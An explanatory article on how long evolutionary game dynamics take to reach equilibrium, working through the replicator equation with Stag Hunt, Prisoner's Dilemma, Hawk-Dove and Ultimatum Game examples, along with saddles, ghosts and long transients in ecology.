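# How long evolutionary game dynamics take to reach equilibrium

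## What does it mean for a population to reach equilibrium in time?

Evolutionary game theory studies how behaviours spread or die out in a large population whose members interact repeatedly, when the success of each behaviour depends on how common the others are. The biologist John Maynard Smith founded it in the 1970s, partly to explain why animals often settle contests by display instead of injury. Economists took it up in the late 1980s, once they saw that the same equations can describe people who copy whoever is doing well. Sandholm's survey of the field, *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2007), also lists uses in transport, computer science and sociology.

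Most predictions in evolutionary game theory are about an equilibrium, a state in which the make-up of the population stops changing. A few lines of algebra are often enough to find one, but working out how long a population takes to reach it is usually harder. The population can take so long that a correct prediction of its equilibrium is useless for predicting its make-up over the next ten generations.

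### A game and a rule of motion

The Stag Hunt is a standard example of a coordination game, in which it pays to do what others do. Two people each choose between hunting hare and hunting stag. A hare hunter always catches something. A stag hunter succeeds only if the partner hunts stag too. With a hare worth 2 and a share of a stag worth 3, a hunter earns:

| | Partner hunts hare | Partner hunts stag |
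|---|---|---|
| Hunts hare | 2 | 2 |
| Hunts stag | 0 | 3 |

In the population version of this game, a very large number of people meet in random pairs, and a share x of them hunt stag. A stag hunter is paired with another stag hunter with probability x and so earns 3x on average, while a hare hunter earns 2 whatever the others do. The average payoff across the population is 3x² + 2(1 − x).

The replicator equation, which Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced in 1978, turns these payoffs into movement:

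dx/dt = x × (3x − average payoff)

The left side is the speed at which the share of stag hunters changes. The bracket is their payoff minus the population's average, so their share grows when they earn more than average and shrinks when they earn less. The bracket is multiplied by x because strategies spread by reproduction or imitation, so there must already be stag hunters to breed or be copied. If x is zero, it stays at zero, however high the payoff from stag hunting would be. Substituting the average payoff and simplifying gives dx/dt = x(1 − x)(3x − 2). For example, when 80% of the population hunts stag, stag hunters earn 2.4 against an average of 2.32, and their share rises at a rate of 6.4 percentage points per unit of time.

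The population is at rest when everyone hunts hare, when everyone hunts stag, and when exactly two thirds hunt stag. All three states are Nash equilibria, meaning that no one can gain by switching strategy alone. (Rest and Nash equilibrium do not always coincide. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting always pays more, a population made up entirely of cooperators is at rest under the replicator equation because it contains no defector to imitate.)

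The two-thirds mixture is nevertheless unstable. One extra stag hunter makes stag the better choice, and the population moves away. Maynard Smith's concept of an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) excludes states like this. An ESS is a strategy that, once common, drives out any rare alternative. This requires that, for every kind of mutant, incumbents earn more than mutants whenever the mutants make up a small enough fraction ε of the population. Hunting hare is an ESS, since incumbents earn 2 and stag-hunting mutants earn 3ε. Hunting stag is also an ESS, since incumbents earn 3(1 − ε), which is more than the mutants' 2 as long as ε is less than a third.

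The game has two evolutionarily stable outcomes, all stag and all hare. Each has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the population ends up there. The population moves to all stag if more than two thirds of it plays stag at the start, and to all hare if less than two thirds does. All stag pays better, but all hare has the larger basin. All hare is also the risk-dominant equilibrium, because hare earns more on average than stag (2 versus 1.5) when the others are evenly split between the two.

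The definition of an ESS does not refer to time. It compares payoffs in a given mixture, so dividing every payoff by ten leaves the ESSs unchanged, although the replicator equation then runs ten times more slowly. Sandholm describes a less obvious case, Maynard Smith's version of the equation, which divides each strategy's growth rate by the population's average payoff. In a game with a single population, this changes the speed but not the path. For the Stag Hunt above, Maynard Smith's version is between 1.7 and 3 times slower, depending on the population's current mix of strategies, and the list of ESSs does not show which version is running. Under the replicator equation, a population that starts close enough to an ESS will eventually return to it, but the definition does not specify how close it must start or how long the return will take.

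### Measuring the wait

Convergence time is the time a process needs to come within a stated distance of its predicted resting state. The distance has to be part of the definition, because under the replicator equation a mixed population approaches all stag without ever quite arriving. Solving the equation for the Stag Hunt gives these times:

| Stag hunters at the start | Time until 99% hunt stag | Time until 99.99% hunt stag |
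|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.2 | 8.9 |
| 67% | 10.2 | 14.8 |
| 66.7% | 13.6 | 18.3 |

The population takes more than twice as long to reach 99% if it starts at 67% instead of 80%. As the starting share approaches two thirds, this time grows without limit, because the two strategies then earn almost the same payoff and selection changes their shares very slowly. This game therefore has no single convergence time, and a worst case over all starting points would be infinite. The chosen distance from equilibrium has a milder effect here, with each tenfold reduction in that distance adding about 2.3 units of time.

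The point at which a simulation seems to reach equilibrium can depend on how strictly one tests for change. *Learning To Be Imperfect* (Gale, Binmore and Samuelson, 1995) simulated the Ultimatum Game, in which a proposer offers part of a sum of money, here 40 units, and a responder either accepts or leaves both with nothing. The simulation used the replicator equation with some noise, in the form of players who mistake the game for another one and pick up an arbitrary strategy. In one run, the noise affected 1 in 100 proposers and 1 in 10,000 responders. When the shares of the different offers first stopped changing in the first five decimal places, after roughly 12 strategy reviews per player, the most common offer was 9. By the time the shares had stopped changing in the first fifteen decimal places, the most common offer was 1.

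Even at five decimal places, the stopping rule picked out a state that the population would later leave, because it measured how fast the population was changing rather than how far it was from its final state. A population can change very slowly while still far from that state, and a researcher who doesn't know the final state in advance can judge only by the rate of change.

In a finite population, chance can move the population into a state and out of it again, so two quantities replace the single convergence time. The hitting time is the expected time to reach a set of states, and the exit time is the expected time to leave it. Ellison, Fudenberg and Imhof (2016), in *Fast convergence in evolutionary models*, use both ideas to define fast convergence. First, the process must reach the set quickly, meaning that the expected time to reach it from the worst possible start stays below some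 fixed bound as the population grows without limit. Second, it must leave slowly, meaning that the probability of leaving the set within any fixed period shrinks to zero as the population grows. A long average exit time isn't enough to meet this second condition. If 99 runs in 100 leave at once and the hundredth stays for a million periods, the average exit time is 10,000 periods, even though 99 of the runs left immediately.

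When mutation never stops, the population has no final state, but the probability of finding it in each state settles down. These settled probabilities form the stationary distribution. Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012) study the mixing time, which measures how long the whole distribution takes to settle, not how long the population takes to reach any one state.

All of these times need a unit, and the choice can make the same process look fast or slow. In the model of Ellison and colleagues, one randomly chosen person can revise at each step. If a million people revise 20 times each, that is 20 million steps but only 20 revisions per person. Counting steps therefore makes large populations look slow, more or less by construction. For this reason, Kreindler and Young (2011), in *Fast Convergence in Evolutionary Equilibrium Selection*, count revisions per person until a stated share of the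 population has adopted the new strategy. This is sensible when people revise independently, but other conventions are defensible too. Ellison and colleagues point out that if people in larger populations receive proportionately more information per day, and the model counts every piece of information as a period, a wait that grows in proportion to the population could still count as fast.

Comparing models also requires care with units of time. *Muddling Through* (Binmore and Samuelson, 1994) compares how fast two models converge, one with steps of fixed length and the other with steps that shrink towards zero. It first scales time so that each agent revises once per unit of time on average in both models. Converting such units into years requires knowing how often the real agents revise, which no model supplies.

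### Four periods

Binmore and Samuelson divide a population's evolution into four periods. A Stag Hunt that starts with 70% of the population hunting stag illustrates the first three. In the short run, the population has had little time to change, so the share is still near 70%. In the medium run, selection raises the share. In the long run, the population settles at an equilibrium that depends on where it started. Here everyone ends up hunting stag, because 70% is above the tipping point of two thirds.

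In the ultralong run, random mistakes move the population between equilibria. Sooner or later, enough people switch to hare by mistake at about the same time to push the share hunting stag below two thirds, and the population moves to the other equilibrium. Later it may come back. Over a long enough period, the fraction of time it spends near each equilibrium settles to a value that doesn't depend on where it started. Often the population spends nearly all its time near one equilibrium. Theorists call a state stochastically stable if the fraction of time spent there does not shrink to zero as the noise does.

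*Learning, Mutation, and Long Run Equilibria in Games* (Mailath, Kandori and Rob, 1993) uses "long-run equilibria" for the states that survive ongoing mutation, but Binmore and Samuelson call that timescale the ultralong run. A reader who takes the 1993 phrase in Binmore and Samuelson's sense of "long run" may expect to see within a few dozen revisions an outcome that requires an improbable series of mutations. The four-period vocabulary is safer because it gives the two timescales different names.

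None of the periods has a fixed length. Gale and colleagues apply the scheme to laboratory experiments, where the social norms that subjects bring with them govern the short run, and the medium run begins when subjects start to learn. They guess that the ultralong run is too long to matter for the experiments available to them, and they agree that much of the data consists of medium-run snapshots. They still defend theories of the long run because long-run predictions often depend only on the broad features of a learning process, while medium-run predictions depend on its fine details. This is a good reason for theorists to prefer the long run, but it is less helpful to someone who needs to know what a population will be doing by a particular date.

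### When an equilibrium is a forecast

Kreindler and Young report a common criticism that ultralong-run predictions may take exceptionally long to come true. Ellison and colleagues accept that the eventual outcome is relevant only if a population of realistic size reaches it in a reasonable time. The most useful standard for a reasonable time is how long the game stays the same. Payoffs change when prices, technology or the environment change, and new strategies appear. An equilibrium is therefore a forecast only if the population converges before the game changes. To compare the two times, both must be in the same unit, and the convergence time must run from the population's actual starting point to a stated distance from equilibrium.

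Let one unit of time in the Stag Hunt be a year, and suppose that after five years hares become more plentiful, so that hunting them pays 2.4 instead of 2. The tipping point moves from two thirds to 80%. A population that started with 80% hunting stag has passed 99% by then and continues towards all stag. One that started at 67% has reached only about 75%, which is below the new tipping point, so it turns back towards hare. Both populations began in the basin of all stag, which was an ESS before and after the change.

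For a random process, an equilibrium passes the test if the hitting time is shorter than the duration of the game and the exit time is long enough that the population is still at the equilibrium at the time being forecast. An equilibrium that fails the test can still indicate which way the population is heading, as it did for the first five years in the example, but the forecast then has to be based on the population's path and speed.

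The question arises for artificial intelligence because some researchers expect competition among AI systems to select which values those systems have. Chassang (2026), in *Interactive Alignment*, uses the replicator equation and evolutionary stability to predict which written principles survive among competing AI agents, in a model where sharing output with humans slows an agent's own expansion. By contrast, *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) presents a model in which selection can favour systems that benefit humans, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that AI is selected for pleasing its users, not for dominating them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) leaves open which concepts from evolutionary game theory apply to artificial agents. Whichever direction selection takes, how much it affects the systems people will use depends on how many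 rounds of training, deployment and replacement it needs.

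## How fast does selection act when one strategy is simply better?

The waiting time is easiest to work out when one strategy earns more than its rival by the same amount whatever everyone else does. The Prisoner's Dilemma can have this property. In Sandholm's version, two cooperators earn 2 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector who meets a cooperator earns 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. A defector earns 1 more than a cooperator would against either kind of partner, so the advantage stays at 1 however common defection becomes.

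### The odds grow exponentially

Let x be the share of the better strategy and s its advantage. Its payoff exceeds the population's average by (1 − x)s, because only the 1 − x who play the other strategy pull the average down. The replicator equation becomes

dx/dt = s × x(1 − x)

This is easier to solve in terms of odds. The odds of the better strategy are x/(1 − x), its share divided by its rival's, so a share of 80% means odds of 4. The natural logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, rises at the constant rate s, and the odds themselves therefore grow as e^(st). To go from a share of x to a share of 1 − x, the log-odds must climb from −ln((1 − x)/x) to +ln((1 − x)/x), which takes

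t = (2/s) × ln((1 − x)/x)

With s = 0.1, the better strategy takes 20 × ln 99, or about 92, time units to grow from 1% to 99% of the population. In Sandholm's Prisoner's Dilemma, where s = 1, defectors take about 9 time units.

Starting from an even smaller share costs surprisingly little. At s = 0.1:

| Starting share | Time to reach 99% |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 92 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 138 |
| 1 in a million | 184 |
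| 1 in a billion | 253 |

A strategy that starts ten thousand times rarer, at one in a million instead of one in a hundred, needs only twice as long. While a strategy is rare it multiplies at a nearly constant rate, so each tenfold increase takes the same time, here 23 units. (The equation assumes an unlimited population. In a real one, a strategy with a handful of users may die out by chance before its advantage tells.)

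In the one-in-a-million case, the better strategy's share stays below 1% for the first 92 of the 184 units, so a graph of it looks flat. Rabani, Schulman and Sinclair (2024) had the same problem in *Diversity in Evolutionary Dynamics* when they simulated two competing species. When one variant of a gene had almost taken over, they could hardly see any progress in the shares. They could see it when they used a different coordinate, equal to half the log-odds.

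The log-odds rule also covers more than two strategies and advantages that change. Hirota (2026), in *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics*, starts from the general rule that the logarithm of the ratio between two strategies' shares changes at a rate equal to the difference between their payoffs. If that difference varies, its average over time replaces s. If it never falls below some minimum, using the minimum as s gives an upper limit on the wait.

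Hirota uses this to derive an explicit upper bound on convergence time in games between two populations. If 80% of each population hunts stag at the start of the earlier Stag Hunt example, stag hunting has an initial advantage of 0.4, and the bound for reaching 99% stag hunting is about 8 units of time. The actual time is 4.2 units, because the advantage grows towards 1 as stag hunting spreads.

A time limit within a factor of two is useful, but it applies only where the target strategy's advantage is already secure, and such starting points become rare as the number of strategies grows. Hirota generated 100 random games of each size and picked one equilibrium in each as the target. With two strategies per player, the limit covered 63% of starting points on average. With four, it covered less than 2%, although 68% of starting points eventually led to the target. The limit therefore doesn't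 apply to the early part of most paths that reach the target.

### Counting in generations

Many populations change in discrete generations, where each strategy's share grows or shrinks by a factor equal to its fitness divided by the average fitness. The odds of the better strategy then grow each generation by the ratio w of the two fitnesses. Going from 1% to 99% means raising the odds from 1/99 to 99, a factor of 9,801, so doing it in n generations requires w to be the nth root of 9,801:

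| Generations available | Fitness ratio needed per generation |
|---|---|
| 3 | 21.4 |
| 5 | 6.3 |
| 10 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 1.1 |

A 10% advantage per generation is decisive over a hundred generations, but in five it moves a strategy only from 1% of the population to 1.6%. Over short horizons, such as a handful of AI model generations, a favoured strategy that starts out rare therefore needs very strong selection to spread widely. A strategy that is already established needs weaker selection. For example, going from 10% to 90% in five generations takes a fitness ratio of 2.4 per generation.

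The odds grow exponentially under the replicator equation, but other rules lead to different speeds. *Higher Order Game Dynamics* (2012) studies rules with momentum, in which payoffs set the acceleration of the log-odds instead of their rate of change. With an advantage of 0.1, a strategy starting from rest goes from 1% to 99% in about 14 time units under the second-order version, compared with 92 under the replicator equation.

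### Closing in on an equilibrium

In many games, a strategy's advantage depends on the mix of strategies and disappears at equilibrium. Sandholm's example is Maynard Smith's Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals contest a resource worth v by either displaying or escalating. Two displayers share the resource, and an escalator takes all of it from a displayer. Two escalators fight, and each is equally likely to win v or lose c through injury, where c is greater than v.

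If a share x of the population escalates, escalating has an advantage of (v − cx)/2. This is positive when escalators are scarce and negative when they are common, so the population moves towards the mixture x = v/c from either side. With v = 2 and c = 4, the equilibrium is half escalators. Near equilibrium, the gap shrinks at a rate of about 0.5 times its current size, so it decays as e^(−0.5t) and each tenfold reduction takes 4.6 units of time.

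With more strategies, a population can be off its equilibrium in several directions at once. In certain directions, a small displacement simply shrinks or grows at a rate proportional to its size, and the constant of proportionality is called an eigenvalue. A negative eigenvalue, such as the −0.5 in the Hawk-Dove example, means that the displacement shrinks. (If the population spirals in, the eigenvalue is a complex number, and its real part gives the rate.) When every displacement shrinks, the fast ones soon vanish, and the slowest determines how much longer the population takes to get close to equilibrium.

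Suppose that 90% of a population plays an ESS, and two intruding strategies hold 5% each. One earns 1 less than the incumbents and the other 0.1 less, which makes the eigenvalues −1 and −0.1. After 10 units of time, the first intruder is down to about 2 in a million, while the second still has nearly 2%. The first takes about 6 units to fall below 1 in 10,000, and the second takes about 62. The intruders' average disadvantage, 0.55, is therefore a poor guide to how long it takes for both to become rare.

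### When the advantage fades

The rate of convergence near a stable equilibrium can be close to zero. In the Hawk-Dove game, this rate is v(c − v)/(2c), where v is the value of the resource and c is the cost of injury. If c falls from 4 to 2.1 while v stays at 2, each tenfold reduction in the distance to equilibrium takes 48 time units instead of 4.6.

At c = 2 the exponential approach breaks down altogether. Escalators who fight now earn 0 on average, which is also what a displayer earns against an escalator. Subtracting 2 from both payoffs against a displayer does not alter the difference between the strategies, and it leaves a very simple game:

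| | Partner escalates | Partner displays |
|---|---|---|
| Escalates | 0 | 0 |
| Displays | 0 | −1 |

Displaying now does badly only against other displayers. As they become rarer, they meet each other less often, and their disadvantage shrinks along with their share. If y is the share of displayers, their disadvantage is also y, and

dy/dt = −y²(1 − y)

Under a constant disadvantage, the right side would contain y where this has y², so that halving the share would halve its rate of decline. Here, when y is small, halving the share cuts the rate to a quarter. Solving the equation gives these times:

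| Fall in the share of displayers | Constant disadvantage of 1 | Disadvantage equal to the share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% to 10% | 2.2 | 10.2 |
| 10% to 1% | 2.4 | 92.4 |
| 1% to 0.1% | 2.3 | 902 |

In the right-hand column, each tenfold reduction in the displayers' share takes about ten times as long as the one before, so over long periods the share falls roughly as 1/t. Escalating is still an ESS because escalators earn more than displayers when displayers are rare, although that advantage shrinks to zero as the displayers disappear.

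The 1/t decline depends on an exact tie. If displayers earned 0.01 less in every encounter, their share would fall from 10% to 0.1% in about 233 time units instead of 995, because this small constant disadvantage would outweigh the other one once that had faded. That is still far longer than the 4.7 units needed with a constant disadvantage of 1. The fading delays escalators' rise to 90% from 2 units to 10, but it could delay the disappearance of displayers almost indefinitely.

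### Proved rates in coordination games

Chastain, Livnat and colleagues (2012), in *Multiplicative Updates in Coordination Games and the Theory of Evolution*, model the genes of a sexually reproducing species as players in a coordination game. A gene's strategies are its variants, called alleles, and every gene receives the same payoff, the fitness of the whole organism. The researchers show that when all fitness values are close to 1, natural selection follows a discrete-generation version of the replicator equation. Selection can be slow in this case. If every fitness value is within 1% of 1, the ratio between two alleles' fitnesses is at most 1.01/0.99, so an allele needs at least 460 generations to rise from a frequency of 1% to 99%.

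In *Natural Selection as an Inhibitor of Genetic Diversity*, Mehta, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) prove that in two-player coordination games such a process reaches a pure equilibrium, with a single allele left for each gene, from almost every starting point. The proof requires the fitness values in each row and column of the payoff table to be distinct. It gives no general rate of convergence, but they also identify a special case in which convergence is extremely fast.

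In this special case, the players earn something only if they choose the same strategy. The ratio between two strategies' payoffs then squares every generation. Suppose that matching on the first strategy pays 1 and matching on the second pays 3, and that 30% of each population starts with the second. Its payoff is 0.9 against 0.7 for the first, a ratio of only 1.29. The share playing the second strategy then develops as follows:

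| Generation | Share playing the second strategy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 30% |
| 1 | 36% |
| 2 | 48% |
| 3 | 71% |
| 4 | 95% |
| 5 | 99.9% |
| 6 | 99.99997% |

Selection is fast here because the payoff table contains zeros. In this model payoffs are numbers of offspring, so a strategy that finds almost no partners leaves almost no offspring. Adding 10 to every payoff would change nothing in the continuous replicator equation, which depends only on payoff differences. In discrete generations, however, it would make the losing strategy's fitness 10 against the winner's 13 near the end, and each tenfold reduction in the loser's share would take almost 9 generations. We therefore can't infer similarly fast convergence in populations where the losers still reproduce reasonably well. Chastain and colleagues' model of weak selection is an extreme example of such a population.

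A general speed guarantee must cover populations that start very close to an unstable mixture and stay there for a long time. To prevent this, Mehta, Piliouras and colleagues (2015), in *Mutation, Sexual Reproduction and Survival in Dynamic Environments*, add a small random disturbance of size δ in each generation. They also remove any allele whose share falls below δ, since otherwise no share would reach zero in finite time. Away from rest states, selection raises average fitness by at least a minimum amount per generation, which cannot go on for long because fitness has an upper limit. Near an unstable mixture, the noise pushes the population away. Alleles disappear one after another until each gene has only one left.

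For a given maximum fitness and a given chance of failure, the upper limit on the number of generations grows in proportion to n ln n/(δ⁶γ⁴), where n is the number of alleles per gene, δ is the size of the disturbance and γ is the smallest difference between two fitness values. This limit is polynomial, so the wait cannot grow exponentially with the number of alleles. The limit is useless as a forecast, however, because with 10 alleles, a disturbance of 0.001 and a smallest fitness difference of 0.01, it exceeds 10²⁷ generations, and the true time may be a tiny fraction of that.

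### Strategies that lose only after others have gone

In all these examples, the losing strategy was at a disadvantage as soon as the population was near its final state, but some strategies become inferior only after another one has disappeared. *Multi-Agent Learning for Iterative Dominance Elimination* (Wu, Xu and Yao, 2021) illustrates this with George Akerlof's market for used cars. A third of the cars are worth $1,000 to buyers, a third $500 and a third nothing, and buyers cannot tell them apart. Buyers who pay more than the average value of $500 therefore lose money. Once buyers stop offering more than that, owners of the best cars, who value them at $800, withdraw. The average value falls to $250, buyers lower their offers again, and owners of the middling cars, who want $400, withdraw too, leaving only the worthless cars.

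A strategy is strictly dominated if another one earns more whatever the other players do. Removing such strategies can leave others dominated in the smaller game, and the process can continue through many rounds. *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies* (2011) credits Nachbar (1990), Samuelson and Zhang (1992) and Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) with showing, each for a different class of dynamics, that strategies removed in this way die out. *Learning in games via reinforcement and regularization* (2014) extends the result to a broad family of learning rules that includes the replicator equation. These results concern the limit, and *Learning Rationalizable Equilibria in Multiplayer Games* (2022) points out that Hofbauer and Weibull's theorem gives no guarantee for any finite time.

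The log-odds rule gives the total time when strategies disappear one after another. If each strategy keeps level with its rival until the stage in which it starts to lose, the stage times add up, so three stages of 10 units take 30. The total is longer if the strategy that will lose next gains ground in the meantime. Suppose that strategy A takes 10 units of time to disappear, and that while it is present, C gains on B by 2 units of log-odds per unit of time. After A has gone, B gains on C by 1 unit of log-odds per unit of time. By then B is 20 units of log-odds behind, with a share of about 2 in a billion, so it needs another 20 units of time just to draw level. A strategy in the same position at the next stage will have been losing ground for 30 units of time and will need 60 more. The stages end at about 10, 30, 90 and 270 units, so each new stage triples the total.

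Wu and colleagues prove that this can happen to a large family of learning algorithms, which keep a running score for each action and favour those with high scores. The family includes exponential weights, a discrete counterpart of the replicator equation. In their test game, two players each choose a number from 1 to K and earn that number unless they overshoot, which carries a heavy penalty. The first player overshoots by choosing a number more than one above the second player's, and the second by choosing any number above the first player's. Eliminating dominated actions takes 2K − 2 steps and leaves both players choosing K, which is the best outcome for both.

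If the penalty is at least 3K², the chance that one of the players is still avoiding K after 3^(K−2) rounds is at least one in four. With K = 12, that is about 59,000 rounds for 22 steps of elimination. With K = 22, it is about 3.5 billion rounds for 42 steps. The result is given in rounds because the time variable of a continuous equation can be rescaled freely, so a rate in continuous time does not translate directly into a number of rounds.

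The delay comes from the accumulated lead, so limiting the lead shortens the delay. Wu and colleagues designed an algorithm that gradually discounts old payoffs and proved that it needs only polynomially many rounds. Mutation can limit the lead in a population in a similar way. In the example with A, B and C, if mutation keeps every strategy's share above 1 in 10,000, no strategy has to grow from a smaller share than that, and each stage after the first takes about 14 units. Each additional stage then adds to the total time instead of multiplying it.

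It is also hard to tell from payoffs whether a long elimination has finished. Wu and colleagues show that, with K = 10 and a penalty of 10, players can follow patterns of play in which none of them could gain more than a billionth by deviating, yet they never reach the equilibrium and together earn at most half of what it would give them. Such a population would seem to be at equilibrium to anyone who measured its distance from equilibrium by how much players could still gain.

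## Why does a population linger near states it will later leave?

A population may be in a metastable state, which looks stable for a very long time before the population eventually leaves it. Under the replicator equation, change always slows near an equilibrium, either because the alternative strategies are rare or because payoff differences shrink. It can slow just as much near a state that repels the population, and even near one that is no longer an equilibrium.

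### Passing a saddle

A saddle is a rest state that attracts a population from some directions and repels it in others. In the earlier Stag Hunt, all stag becomes a saddle if we add a strategy that earns more than stag hunters do in that state. Suppose the new strategy is fishing, which earns 3.5 whatever the others do, and that a stag hunter whose partner fishes catches nothing. Without fishers, a population in which 80% hunt stag and the rest hunt hare moves to all stag. If one person in a million fishes at the start, the population still moves close to all stag and stays there while the fishers multiply, but eventually everyone fishes.

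Near all stag, fishers earn λ = 0.5 more than everyone else, so their share grows by a factor of e^(0.5t). To grow from a small share y₀ to a share d takes

t = (1/λ) × ln(d/y₀)

The full equations, which include the initial move to all stag, give these times:

| Fishers at the start | Time until 1% of the population fishes |
|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 16 |
| 1 in a billion | 30 |
| 1 in a trillion | 43 |

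In the first row, the population is almost entirely stag hunters from about time 4 to time 16. Fishing then spreads from 1% to 99% in only 7 time units, because each new fisher leaves the stag hunters with fewer useful partners.

The wait depends only on the logarithm of the starting share, so making fishers a thousand times rarer adds just 14 units. The size of their advantage matters more. If fishing paid 3.05 instead of 3.5, the wait in the first row would be about 150 units. In a game with large payoff differences, then, a saddle holds a population for long only if the population comes extremely close to it. That can happen when the eventual winner loses ground on the way there, as in the long chains of elimination described earlier. (In some cyclic games, the population comes closer to the saddles with every round.)

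Mistakes limit how long a population lingers near such a state. If one stag hunter in 10,000 switches to fishing by mistake in each unit of time, fishers reach 1% of the population within about 8 units, however rare they were at the start.

### The remnant of a vanished equilibrium

An equilibrium can hold a population back even after it has ceased to exist. The standard example is the equation

dx/dt = μ + x²

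When μ is negative, there is a stable rest state at −√(−μ) and an unstable one at +√(−μ). As μ rises towards zero, the two move together and merge. When μ is positive, no rest state remains and x always increases, but near x = 0 it increases only at a speed of about μ. Adding up the time spent at every value of x, which means integrating 1/(μ + x²), gives a total of

t = π/√μ

The passage takes 31 units of time if μ is 0.01 and 314 if μ is 0.0001. The population spends half of that time in the short stretch between −√μ and +√μ, a slow region that mathematicians call a ghost.

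Dividing μ by a hundred multiplies the wait near a ghost by ten, whereas starting a hundred times closer to a saddle only adds a fixed amount to the wait there. The delay near a ghost also doesn't require a special starting point, since every path from negative to positive x runs through the slow stretch.

The Stag Hunt can have a ghost too. Suppose that everyone hunts hare at first, and that in each unit of time a share m of the hare hunters switches to stag on a whim. Adding this to the replicator equation gives dx/dt = (1 − x)(3x² − 2x + m). With m = 0.33, the population settles with 30% hunting stag. Once m exceeds one third, that rest state is gone and the population ends up at all stag, but it may take a long time to get there:

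| Share of hare hunters switching per unit of time (m) | Time until 99% hunt stag |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.34 | 35 |
| 0.334 | 107 |
| 0.3334 | 335 |

With m = 0.334, between 30% and 37% of the population hunts stag for 78 of the 107 time units. Someone who watched for part of that time would have trouble telling this population from the one with m = 0.33, which stays at 30% for good. A similar delay occurs in a model that combines ecology with evolution. Simulations of that model in *Nullclines, Subnullclines and the Asymptotic and Transient Attractors in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2026) also support an inverse power law for the length of the delay.

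### Long transients in ecology

Ecologists have collected many examples of populations that linger. Hastings, Abbott and colleagues (2018), in *Transient Phenomena in Ecology*, speak of a long transient when a pattern persists for a long but limited time and then gives way to another pattern much more quickly. Morozov, Abbott and colleagues (2020), in *Long transients in ecology*, tighten the definition. They require the environment to stay constant throughout, and they require that changing some parameter could make the transient last as long as one likes. The two reviews distinguish these main causes:

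| Cause | What the duration depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a saddle (a "crawl-by") | Proportional to 1/λ, and longer the closer the approach | Laboratory flour beetles whose numbers stay nearly constant before they begin to oscillate |
| A vanished equilibrium (a "ghost") | An inverse power of the distance from the point where the equilibrium disappeared | Shallow Dutch lakes that stay clear after clear water has stopped being stable |
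| Fast and slow processes in one system | Proportional to the ratio of the two speeds | Outbreaks of budworm, an insect that breeds much faster than the trees it eats |
| Many dimensions, for example through space or time delays | Can grow exponentially with the size of the system | Laboratory communities of many microbes |
| Random disturbances | The strength of the noise | Swings in the numbers of Dungeness crabs |

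A transient can be called long even if it lasts only a few generations. In a study of about 70 lakes, low water levels let plants grow, and the plants cleared the water. When the water rose again, some lakes turned murky at once and others stayed clear for more than four years. Hastings and colleagues put the length of this transient at one to five plant generations, while some of their other examples last 50 generations or more.

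Long transients also make sudden changes in behaviour harder to explain. A population that leaves a saddle or a ghost changes suddenly, although nothing around it has changed or the decisive event happened long before. The recent cause that people usually look for, such as a change in payoffs, may therefore not exist. A long period of calm is also weak evidence of stability.

The effects of noise on transients vary. Hastings and colleagues explain that noise makes the length of a transient more variable and can sustain oscillations that would otherwise die out. According to *Nonequilibrium Transient Centers in Continuous-Time Systems* (2026), it may also shorten the delay at a ghost, or create apparent transients by knocking a system back and forth between stable states. *Ghost channels and ghost cycles guiding long transients in dynamical systems* (2023) finds that models built on ghosts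 describe long transients in noisy systems better than the traditional models built on saddles. Koch (2026), in *Generalized saddle-node ghosts and their composite structures in dynamical systems*, notes that researchers have far fewer concepts and software tools for classifying transients than for long-run behaviour. Morozov, Feudel and colleagues (2024), in *Long-living transients in ecological models*, still list open questions about how transients work in real ecosystems.

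### Why some responders go on rejecting low offers

The best-studied case of lingering in evolutionary game theory is the Ultimatum Game. A proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and if the responder rejects the offer, both get nothing. Rejecting a positive offer costs the responder money, so game theorists traditionally predicted the subgame-perfect equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium in which every planned response would still be the best one if the occasion arose. Here, responders accept any offer and proposers offer next to nothing. In experiments, however, people typically offer around half, and many responders reject small offers.

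Gale and colleagues explain the persistence of rejection with a reduced version of the game that has only two offers. The proposer's payoff comes first:

| | Responder accepts low offers | Responder rejects low offers |
|---|---|---|
| High offer | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Low offer | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Let h be the share of proposers who make high offers and a the share of responders who accept low ones. A low offer earns 3a on average and a high offer always earns 2, while accepting earns 1 more than rejecting whenever the offer is low. The replicator equations are therefore

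dh/dt = h(1 − h)(2 − 3a)

da/dt = a(1 − a)(1 − h)

By the log-odds rule, the log-odds of acceptance rise at a rate of 1 − h, the share of low offers, because rejecters earn less than accepters only when someone makes a low offer. If fewer than two thirds of responders accept low offers, those offers earn less than high ones and die out exponentially. The total rise in the log-odds is the area under the curve of the low-offer share over time. If that share starts at z and shrinks at a rate of at least r, the total rise cannot exceed z/r. Because this limit is finite, some rejecters survive for ever.

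Suppose that half of the proposers make low offers at first and 30% of responders accept them. Dividing one equation by the other shows that a²(1 − a)/h stays constant, where a is the share of responders who accept low offers and h is the share of proposers who make high ones. We can use this to calculate where the population stops. Acceptance rises to just over 50%, so almost half of the responders would still reject a low offer when low offers have disappeared. Over all time, the total pressure on rejecters equals the pressure they would face in 0.86 units of time if every offer were low.

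The starting point matters a great deal. When half of the offers are low, the tipping point is an acceptance rate of exactly one third. If 34% of responders accept low offers at the start, high offers still spread at first, reach 97%, and stay above 90% for about 21 units of time. Meanwhile, the few remaining low offers slowly push acceptance past two thirds. Low offers then become profitable again, and high offers disappear.

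When every proposer makes high offers, selection does not act on responders, so even very weak noise can determine how their behaviour changes. Noise among proposers keeps producing some low offers, which favours responders who accept them. Noise among responders pushes the share who would accept low offers towards one half, if confused responders are equally likely to accept or reject. Gale and colleagues prove that, when noise is very weak, high offers can last only if responders are more than 3 + 2√2, or about 5.8, times as noisy as proposers. Otherwise the population eventually moves to low offers.

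The move can take an extremely long time, because the noise has to do the work. Solving their equations approximately, with one proposer in 100,000 affected by noise, gives these times:

| Responders' noise relative to proposers' | Time for acceptance to rise from one half to two thirds |
|---|---|
| Equal | 38,000 |
| 5 times | 115,000 |
| 5.8 times | 730,000 |
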